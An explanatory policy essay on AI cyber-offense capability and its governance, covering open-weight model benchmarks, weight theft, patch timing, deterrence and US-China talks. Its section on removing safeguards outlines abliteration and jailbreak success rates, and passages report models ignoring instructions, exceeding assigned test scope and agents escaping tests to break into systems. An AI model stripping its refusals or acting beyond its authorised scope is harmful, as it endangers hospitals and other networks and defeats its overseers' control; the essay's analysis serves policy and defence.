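A Security's agents gave every model the same plan and the same suspected weak points, which probably helped the weaker models most. In two tests of GLM-5.2, the choice of such helper software changed the results at least as much as the choice of model did. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that the security company Semgrep tested how well AI systems found web programs that let a user see somebody else's records by changing a number in a request. On a score combining the share of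 flaws found with the share of alarms that were real, GLM-5.2 got 39 percent, two arrangements of Anthropic's Claude Code got 37 and 28 percent, and Semgrep's purpose-built system got 53 to 61 percent. In a test by another company, Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 puzzles, and Claude Opus with Graphistry's own software solved 35.

### Small differences over 32 steps

Two models can look equal on short tests but perform very differently on long attacks, because a small difference in reliability compounds with each step. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps in a row, as in "The Last Ones", and a model cannot recover from a failure. A model that succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time finishes 72 percent of its attacks, while one that succeeds 95 percent of the time finishes 19 percent. Telling these two models apart reliably would take hundreds of attempts at single steps, but far fewer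 attempts at whole attacks.

Real models can retry a failed step, so the calculation exaggerates the effect. But recovering from failure also takes skill, which short tasks with clear goals hardly test. The model has to detect that a password doesn't work, keep track of what it has tried and choose another route, sometimes after many hours of work.

Short tests may also contain too few hard tasks to separate the best models. Only 8 of AISI's 70 tasks were at expert level, and 43 were for beginners and people with up to three years' experience. Two models that solve nearly all the easy tasks will have similar average scores even if one is much better at the hard ones. But AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels.

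GLM-5.2's run through the simulated company fits the idea that long attacks require more than the skills needed for short tasks. The model kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the next step was too hard for the model or whether it failed to sustain a long plan. AISI also treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few networks.

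The gap may not matter for many attackers. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, but it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If each run cost the $46 that AISI estimated for GLM-5.2, a gang could expect one complete takeover for about $460, as long as its victims were as badly defended as the simulated company. A person who takes over whenever the model gets stuck, as Aur0ra's hackers did, only needs a model that is good at short tasks.

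### Removing the safeguards

The only safeguards that come with a model's downloaded weights are its trained refusals, because the filters, logs and account bans are part of the hosting service.

The owner of a copy can also remove the model's refusals. In a technique called abliteration, an engineer compares the model's internal activity on requests it refuses with its activity on requests it answers. Much of the difference usually lies in a single pattern. The engineer then alters the weights so that the model can no longer produce this pattern, and it largely stops refusing. Anthropic's researchers did this to GLM-5.3, and according to Kumari the model could still perform most of its normal tasks.

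Few attackers would need to go that far. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious tasks, but it refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI gave it without stating a criminal purpose. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task in AISI's tests, but it complied after the testers asked again a few times.

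Z.ai also can't repair or withdraw a model that is on other people's computers. When researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new filter and applied it to every customer. If Z.ai trained a safer GLM-5.3, attackers could keep using the old one. Z.ai receives no logs from private copies either, so it would not find out about an attack unless the victim or the police investigated. Companies that rent out GLM-5.3 could add their own filters and logs, but a criminal can choose a company that doesn't, or rent the chips and run the model himself.

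### Copying, theft and the supply of chips

A developer that is behind can catch up faster through distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8". They have not proved it, and the model's developer, Z.ai, did not respond to a request for comment. GPT-5.5 dates from April and GLM-5.2 from June, so any distillation of GPT-5.5 would have had to happen quickly.

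Restriction probably makes hacking skill harder to copy than other skills. A foreign developer can open accounts with OpenAI or Anthropic, collect ordinary programming answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. But the safeguards block many requests for exploits, and only vetted organisations can use Mythos, so the new model would program well but hack less well. The Decoder mentions distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor results on exploits.

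Epoch AI's figures fit this explanation. It found that since January 2026 open models have been an average of four months behind in general capability, but six to seven months behind in hacking. However, the hacking figure covers only GLM-5.3, while the four-month average covers several models. Chinese developers may also have put less effort into security tasks until this summer. Whatever the cause, GLM-5.3's progress since June suggests that a developer can improve quickly at writing exploits without access to Mythos.

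Stealing the weights would be faster than distillation because the thief gets the complete capability at once. The sizes of the leading American models are secret, but GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes, and a connection of one gigabit per second can send that in about 43 minutes. If the developer lets only one gigabyte an hour leave the machines that hold the weights, the theft takes more than 13 days, which gives somebody a chance to notice it.

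No such theft from Anthropic or OpenAI appears to be publicly known, though a criminal gang tried to access an unreleased Claude model. A state that succeeded would probably keep its copy secret. Restriction would still keep the model from ordinary criminals, but defenders would have lost their lead over that state without knowing it. If the thief published the weights, defenders would lose their lead over everyone that same day.

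A shortage of computing power may lengthen the lead time. Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, and the United States restricts their sale to China. It is hard to say how much time these controls have added. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average general lag of around three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The controls haven't stopped Chinese developers from following closely, but the lag might have been even shorter without them.

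Once a model is published, the cost of running it stops few attackers. AISI estimated that an attempt at "The Last Ones", at the developers' list prices, cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Chips matter more for an intelligence service that wants to search thousands of programs at once. They also affect how well a given model performs for any user, because success on the simulated networks rises with the computing used per attempt.

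### What a head start is worth

Four or seven months of lead time protects people only if defenders use it to fix flaws, and how much it helps depends on how fast they fix them. Suppose defenders know about a set of flaws when the restricted model appears, and they fix half of the remaining ones every h months. After 2h months, a quarter are still open. After a lead time of L months, the share still open is 2^(−L/h).

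| Time to fix half the flaws (h) | Still open after 4 months | Still open after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 40% | 20% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% |

If defenders fix flaws quickly, the choice between CAISI's estimate and the top of Epoch's range changes the number of unfixed flaws by a factor of two. If they are slow, about two thirds of the flaws remain unfixed even on the more optimistic estimate. Open-source projects look closer to the slow case, since maintainers had fixed only 12 percent of the flaws that Anthropic had disclosed by November.

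The result depends only on the ratio of L to h, so fixing flaws twice as fast has the same effect as restricting the model for twice as long. With h at 12 months, a restriction would have to last 16 months to reduce the share of flaws still open to 40 percent. All estimates of the lag since early 2025 are much shorter than that. A government or company that can't delay its rivals can still pay for more maintainers and technicians.

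The model assumes that the rate of repair stays constant, that "fixed" means users have installed the patch, and that attackers can't use any of the flaws until an open model appears. In practice, owners fix the easy systems first. Suppose 80 percent of machines belong to careful owners who patch half of their remaining vulnerable machines every month, and the other 20 percent are old devices that nobody will ever patch. After four months, 25 percent of all machines are still vulnerable, and after seven months, almost 21 percent are. The additional three months achieve very little because nearly all the machines still vulnerable after four months are old devices that will never be patched.

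It also treats all flaws as equal and counts them one at a time, while an attacker may need only one. If a hospital network started with ten serious flaws and each has a 40 percent chance of still being open, the chance that at least one is open is over 99 percent. Halving each flaw's chance to 20 percent lowers that figure only to 89 percent. Halving the number of open flaws can therefore leave a badly maintained network almost as easy to enter as before. New flaws, and old ones that nobody has found yet, add to the risk.

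Attackers can learn how to exploit a flaw by studying its fix, which in open-source projects is often public before users receive the update. Epoch's researchers gave GLM-5.3 Firefox fixes that were public but not yet released to users, and it turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits required only one click from the victim. For those flaws, the defenders' head start ended when the fix became public, however long Mythos remained restricted. Projects can reduce the danger by publishing a security fix and releasing the update at almost the same time.

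### Z.ai's two-week delay

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai warned about GLM-5.3's skill at finding and exploiting flaws and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the testing. Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model.

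This resembled Project Glasswing for two weeks, and it is the clearest sign so far that a Chinese developer accepts the case for giving defenders a head start. But the benefit was probably small. In the model above, two weeks is enough time to fix 11 percent of the open flaws if half are fixed within three months, and 3 percent if half are fixed within a year. Maintainers took about two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Anthropic reported, so a flaw that a partner found on the first day might have been patched just before the weights came out. Outsiders don't know how many flaws the partners found. The safeguards that Z.ai strengthened did not hold up well in Anthropic's tests a month later.

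Z.ai may also have had commercial motives for the delay. A company attracts attention when it warns that a model is too dangerous to publish immediately, as Anthropic's critics said in April. Still, Z.ai gave up two weeks in a market where a rival can overtake it within a month or two. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, describes the leading Chinese labs as tightly governed and expects them to introduce corrective measures. He also thinks China's AI industry needs stronger checks and more safety testing.

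### The case for publishing the weights

Open weights give defenders several things that Anthropic and OpenAI can't or won't offer. A hospital can run the model on its own machines, so no outside company sees its network plans or patient records. A foreign government can't switch the model off, as the American government did with Fable for a time in June. A security firm that Daybreak rejected can use it without asking anyone. Companies can train it for a particular purpose. Cisco has released Antares, a family of open-weight models that look for flaws in code. Outside researchers can study how the weights work, and CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers without depending on Z.ai.

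Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. That is true of some defences. If a model finds the missing length check in the hospital's scan program, one patch can protect every hospital that installs it.

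Papadatos, of the AI risk organisation SaferAI, thinks Delangue's claim is overstated. He argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, which a hospital cannot do. The events of 2026 mostly support him. A downloaded model improves attackers' and defenders' ability to find flaws equally, but attackers can use what they find immediately, while defenders already have thousands of known flaws left to fix. Until defenders can fix flaws faster, more searching will probably help attackers more than defenders, though not in every case. Defenders gain most in software that nobody has searched yet, such as national tax systems or the products of small medical companies.

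The participants in this debate also have commercial interests in it, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong. Hugging Face depends on open models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publicly warned about open-weight models with near-frontier hacking skills three days after Z.ai's announcement, and OpenAI sells access to competing closed models.

Defenders who do use these models need to watch them carefully. Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce memorised code, but it repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. In A Security's test, DeepSeek's model reported findings outside its assigned lead at least 4.5 percent of the time, compared with less than 2.5 percent for the other models. Such behaviour will hardly matter to a criminal, but a contractor with permission to test one server could find that the model has attacked the machine next to it, which might control a ventilator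 or belong to another company.

A longer delay would keep most of the benefits of openness. If a developer waited six months after finishing a model before publishing the weights, hospitals and researchers would still get a cheap, private tool that nobody could withdraw, though it would be slightly older. In those six months, defenders could fix three quarters of the known flaws at the faster rate of repair, or 29 percent at the slower one. But a developer that waits alone loses users to competitors that publish sooner, and defenders get the full six months only if DeepSeek, Moonshot and the other publishers of comparable models also wait.

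## Deterrence and agreement between rival states

A developer that withholds a model while its competitors publish theirs loses customers. A government that gives up AI hacking while its enemies keep it could lose much more, because foreign spies could search its networks with tools that its own defenders no longer have. Opponents of restraint rely heavily on this argument. It is a convincing reason for a country not to give up the capability altogether, but a much weaker reason for a country that already has the capability to publish it.

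### Giving up the capability

Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to build models that can hack at an expert level. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A can spy almost freely by building, and gets 4 instead of 3. If B builds, A needs the same tools to defend itself, and gets 1 instead of 0. A therefore does better by building, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states build and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

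Inspections could change the result. Suppose A and B promise restraint, and each would discover a secret project by the other with probability q and then quickly build its own models. A state that cheats gets 1 point if it is caught and 4 if it isn't, or 4 − 3q on average. Keeping the promise gives 3 points, so cheating is worse if q is above one third, and even mediocre inspections would be enough to deter it. But if the other state needs so long to catch up that a caught cheater still gets 2.5 points, q has to be above two thirds.

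For hacking skill, q is probably low. Inspectors could count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but they could not learn from either whether the model can write exploits, because that skill comes with general coding ability. They would have to test the model. The owner could give them a weaker version, and might reasonably fear that they would steal the real one. A country outside the agreement could also build the capability, and A and B would then lack the tools to defend themselves against its attacks.

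Restraint looks better if a race would be a disaster for everyone. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* describes *The Manhattan Trap*, a game-theory paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman. They argue that a race to superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost all mental work) defeats its own purpose because it makes war between great powers, loss of control over AI and damage to liberal democracy more likely. These risks would lower the payoff in the table when both countries build. If that payoff fell from 1 to −2, A would do better to show restraint even if B built.

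That may be right about superintelligence, but it doesn't fit the hacking models of 2026 well. Two countries that both have such models may be worse off than two countries without them, but a country that faces them with nothing comparable is probably worse off still. A better reason for calm is that a lead is temporary. An article in Lawfare objects to calling the competition an AI race because it has no finish line. A temporary lead lowers the 4-point payoff for building alone, though the payoff would have to fall a lot before restraint became the better choice.

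### Giving up release

Now suppose A and B both have the models, and each decides whether to publish the weights. A country that publishes gains 1 point in customers and influence, but both countries lose 2 points because criminals everywhere get a better tool.

| | B withholds | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A publishes | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Here A does better by withholding its model, whatever B does. If A publishes the model, criminals will use it against A's own hospitals, even if B has published too. A therefore has reason to withhold its model without a treaty or inspectors.

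The table assumes that the second model does as much harm as the first, which is reasonable only if the second gives criminals something new. If the two models are equally good, a gang that has one gains little from the other, and both countries get 2 when both publish. A should then withhold if B withholds, but publish if B publishes.

A third supplier can remove the reason for restraint. Once a company in country C publishes an equally good model, A and B have already lost the 2 points, and each can gain 1 by publishing too. In general, a country should withhold a model as long as publishing it would cause additional harm at home that exceeds the gain. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 therefore weakened the case for withholding Mythos Preview much more than the case for withholding the stronger American models that came later.

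In practice, companies usually decide whether to publish, and their payoffs differ from their country's. A company gets the new customers but pays for little of the damage to hospitals, so it may publish even when that leaves its country worse off. A government can correct this with liability rules or limits on release, and it doesn't need a rival's consent.

A promise not to publish is also easy to check. Anyone can download a published model and test it, as the American government's testing centre did with GLM-5.2. It is much harder to find out whether a government has secretly given a private model to a gang that works for it.

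### The threat of sabotage

Some strategists prefer deterrence to agreements. The best-known proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. They expect any great power to sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into permanent dominance. It would secretly corrupt the model's training or, if necessary, attack the data centre. They think that if every state knows this, none will dare to seek such dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

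In the first table, a credible threat of sabotage reduces the 4-point payoff for building alone. If that payoff falls below 3, both countries can hold back without trusting each other. Hacking models complicate this because they are among the best tools for sabotage. The country with the strongest model can most easily disrupt its rival's project and protect its own, so deterrence would be least reliable when one side had a clear lead.

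Critics doubt that states could tell when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the proposal underestimates how hard a dangerous project would be to detect. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether its computers are training a weapon or a consumer product. The threat fails if a state misses a dangerous project, and a state that mistakes a harmless project for a bid for dominance may attack needlessly.

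Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, adds that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because everyone recognises a nuclear attack. AI progress has no such line. Mythos Preview sometimes completed the simulated attack on a company, and its next version did so more often. A rival would have had trouble choosing when to send saboteurs. *Refining MAIM*, by MIRI, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, compares the proposal with the usual conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated line and a credible commitment to respond. It concludes that the current proposal does not meet them.

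Another worry is that responses could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical strikes and wider hostilities. MIRI sees some sense in starting with milder methods, which give the target a chance to back down and let the attacker find out whether they work. But if covert sabotage fails, the attacker has to choose between accepting its rival's dominance and bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, treats this as a threat of preventive war and prefers mutual restraint, assurances and resilience.

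In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered the critics by arguing that a superpower that believes its survival is at stake will consider sabotage whether or not anyone has written a strategy for it. They therefore favour adding measures that make this impulse less dangerous. The original proposal includes several such measures: states would explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

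These measures would make an accidental war less likely, but they only partly solve the detection problem. A country that opens its data centres to a rival also helps the rival plan an attack on them. This kind of deterrence was supposed to work without cooperation, but the two sides would still have to agree on how much to show each other.

MAIM is also better suited to stopping a single enormous project than to stopping the spread of hacking capability. Several developers already have models in the same class as Mythos Preview. A state that sabotaged one developer would delay that company and anger a government, but the capability would keep spreading elsewhere.

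A country can reduce the damage from losing a race without threatening anyone. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the US AI industry resilient enough to withstand attacks, which would also make attacking it less tempting. For hospitals and power companies, resilience means quick patching, backups and ways to keep working when computers fail. Resilience raises the 0 that a country gets in the first table when only its rival has the capability. The increase may not be enough to make giving up the capability wise, but resilience helps whatever the rival decides.

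### Keeping the models from terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes that rival states cooperate to keep dangerous AI from criminals and terrorists, with measures modeled on the control of nuclear materials. Governments would track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, developers would protect their model weights from theft, and safeguards would stop ordinary users from getting dangerous help.

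Rival states do share this interest. WannaCry, the worm built on the stolen NSA exploit, also hit Chinese universities and petrol stations. But chip controls do more to stop a gang from training a frontier model than from running one. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips could hold two copies of GLM-5.3's weights, and criminals can rent such a server or break into somebody else's.

Protecting weights from theft helps only if the developer keeps them private. An agreement to keep models with superhuman hacking ability from criminals would therefore have to cover publication too, and China would have to join because Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. Asking China not to publish such models is a smaller request than asking it not to build them. By the reasoning in the second table, China might even benefit from withholding its best models, although its developers would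 lose one of their main advantages over American competitors.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

An article in War on the Rocks, a magazine about security policy, calls Mythos "Anthropic's nuclear moment". The article concedes that no zero-day exploit has killed people on the scale of a nuclear weapon. It makes the comparison because the bomb's makers could not control its use, and because the bomb let a state coerce others without first defeating them in battle.

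| | Nuclear weapon | Hacking model |
|---|---|---|
| Destructiveness | One bomb can destroy a city | Attacks mostly cost money and time, though they can endanger lives |
| Attribution | Satellites and radar can trace a missile launch within minutes | Investigators may need months |
| Secrecy | Tests and enrichment plants are hard to hide | The model looks like any other coding model |
| Copying | A stolen design is not a bomb | Stolen weights are a working model |
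| Rare materials | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Many advanced chips for training, few for use |
| After use | The rest of the arsenal works as before | Victims can patch the flaw, but the model can find others |

The comparison is weakest for coercion. A government can prove that it has a bomb by testing one, and its other bombs will still work. But if it reveals a flaw in a rival's power grid to prove that it can switch the grid off, the rival will repair the flaw. Lohn discusses several earlier claims about cyber conflict that are consistent with this problem, including that capabilities are short-lived and that states gain from using them, not from possessing them.

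A cyber weapon can stop working after it is used, because its target may learn which flaws it exploits and fix them. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, relied on several previously unknown flaws in Windows, which Microsoft patched after researchers discovered the worm in 2010. A state whose AI model finds new flaws every week can give one up to demonstrate its abilities and still have others to use, so hacking could become somewhat more useful for coercion than it has been.

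A War on the Rocks article argues that scholars' earlier warnings against exaggerating cyber power, including that hacking skill rarely produces decisive political results, no longer apply after Mythos. The evidence for this is thin. The article's main reason is that an attacker needs one flaw while a defender has to fix them all, but that was also true before Mythos. Russia began its 2022 invasion of Ukraine by hacking the satellite company Viasat, but Michael Sulmeyer told ChinaTalk that Russia did not really exploit the success.

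A threat to retaliate deters attackers only if the victim can tell whom to punish. The US government took about seven months to formally blame North Korea for the WannaCry attack. AI can make attribution harder, because unrelated groups that use the same model may leave similar code. Even a model's owner may not know at first who is responsible, as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face showed.

The nuclear comparison is most misleading about how long a monopoly lasts. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, and later entrants needed reactors or enrichment plants that inspectors could look for. A War on the Rocks article cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months, and describes even that as optimistic. Under a treaty limiting who may possess hacking models, inspectors would have no material like uranium to count.

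There is also no patch against a nuclear explosion, so giving bombs to more countries would not make anyone safer the way giving hacking models to software makers does. The nuclear precedents that carry over best are modest ones, such as hotlines and agreed warnings, which work without counting anyone's weapons.

### Hacking nuclear forces

AI hacking could directly affect nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's confidence that it could retaliate after an attack. If a government feared that a rival's model could disable its warning systems or block its launch orders, it might put its forces on higher alert, let lower-ranking officers order a launch, or fire early in a crisis. It might do so even if the rival's model had no such ability.

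Disarming a nuclear state by cyberattack would be extremely hard. Suppose a country has 200 warheads and a cyberattack has an independent 95 percent chance of disabling each one. On average, ten would still work, and the chance of disabling all 200 is below 1 in 25,000. Each working warhead could destroy a city, so no sane leader would launch such an attack.

The calculation is too reassuring in one respect, because failures may not be independent. In 2010 a hardware fault cut normal communication with 50 American nuclear missiles for most of an hour. An attacker who found a flaw shared by the whole command system might be able to block everything at once. But nuclear powers keep backup channels, and submarine crews may have orders for what to do if they hear nothing. Much of the equipment is also old and unusual. One American command system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019, and an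 AI company's model was probably never trained on its code.

Isolating nuclear command systems from the internet also helps protect them, though Stuxnet reached isolated machines, probably on USB drives. The attacker's greatest difficulty is that it cannot rehearse the attack. It would have to trust that a flaw it found years ago still existed, and a mistake could destroy its own country. AI hacking is therefore more likely to weaken deterrence by causing fear and false alarms than by making a successful first strike possible. Nuclear powers could reduce this danger by promising to keep out of each other's nuclear command systems, but neither side could confirm that the other had kept its promise.

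### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the leaders reached the agreement during President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official announcements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for SI incidents. China's State Council wrote "AI" in both places, but the texts are otherwise nearly identical. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

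On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

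Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China said the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Bessent reported the one new commitment the next day, saying that both leaders wanted a human involved before any "major military operation". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor this or which operations count as major.

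The commitment to keep a human involved in decisions would restrain hacking very little, because a hasty approval would satisfy it. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to China in 2025, a person approved the important steps, sometimes after only a few minutes of review. A general who approved a list of a thousand targets in one morning would also meet the commitment.

The incident channel could be more useful. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a hospital in Shanghai, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American servers and might suspect the NSA. American officials could call promptly to explain what had happened and give the server addresses, so that the hospital could block the agents. China could then check whether the intrusion stopped, but it could not easily confirm that the intrusion had been an accident, and a spy agency that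 was caught could tell the same story.

The channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call from the American defence secretary. In an AI incident, a government might also fail to call in time unless companies noticed such escapes and reported them to it within hours.

Neither the dialogue nor the channel lets one country verify what the other's models can do. Exchanging test methods would help each side measure its own models on a similar scale, but each would still have to trust the other's results. The talks also don't give China access to Mythos, which Anthropic refused to a Chinese think tank in April.

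### Rules for using the capability

States agreed on some limits for cyber operations before these models existed. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, adopted eleven voluntary norms, and all UN members endorsed them in 2021. Under these norms, states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure, attack its emergency response teams, or knowingly let others use their territory for attacks. They should also try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and encourage people to report flaws responsibly. In 2025 the members agreed to set up a permanent forum to continue the discussion.

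The norms mostly restrict what states do rather than what they own, so they apply equally to attacks with Mythos and attacks with a human team. A victim can also check compliance with some of them without inspecting a foreign laboratory. If investigators trace a power outage to malware, someone has broken a norm, though proving who did it may take months.

The norms leave too much open. In 2024 American agencies said that a Chinese state group, Volt Typhoon, had kept access to some American infrastructure for at least five years, apparently to disrupt it in a future conflict. The group had damaged nothing, so China could claim to have respected the norm against damaging infrastructure even if the accusation was true. AI would make such preparation easier in many more places at once. The norms also don't cover ordinary espionage, and nobody punishes an agency that keeps a flaw secret instead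 of reporting it.

A narrower agreement may be easier to keep. In 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would not steal trade secrets to help their own companies. The security company FireEye reported the next year that successful intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun about a year before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. FireEye's figures show that private companies can help monitor an agreement about how states use hacking. But FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, and a better hacking model would probably help attackers hide more of theirs.

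### Slowing everyone down

In September 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that the industry slow the development of the strongest models. He suggested placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators and that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, but neither promise required a company to slow down.

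The effect of a slowdown on cyber defence depends on who slows down. Suppose open-weight models are four months behind. If only the leading companies pause for four months, open models catch up, and defenders lose the head start that the next restricted model would have given them. If everyone works at half speed, the same gap takes eight months to close, and defenders get twice as long to patch. A pause that excludes trailing companies could therefore make restricted access less valuable, although it would also postpone more dangerous capabilities.

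Evaluators inside a company could confirm that it had not started a large training run and could test its models for hacking skill before release, but they couldn't do either in a foreign military laboratory. Governments could watch for very large training runs there by monitoring chips and electricity, which would be easier than detecting a particular skill. This would still miss some progress, because better helper software and more computing per attempt can make an existing model a better hacker.

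The American government has refused to slow down. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said AI had some bad elements that needed careful management, but he rejected any global regulation that could control or restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Each position suits the country that holds it, since a general slowdown would set back the leader more than the country trying to catch up.

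Bessent argued that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. A lead helps defenders with access to the better models, but it doesn't stop anyone from using GLM-5.3. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The tighter limits could slow China without its consent, but they also give Beijing less reason to ask its own companies to wait. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the same week.
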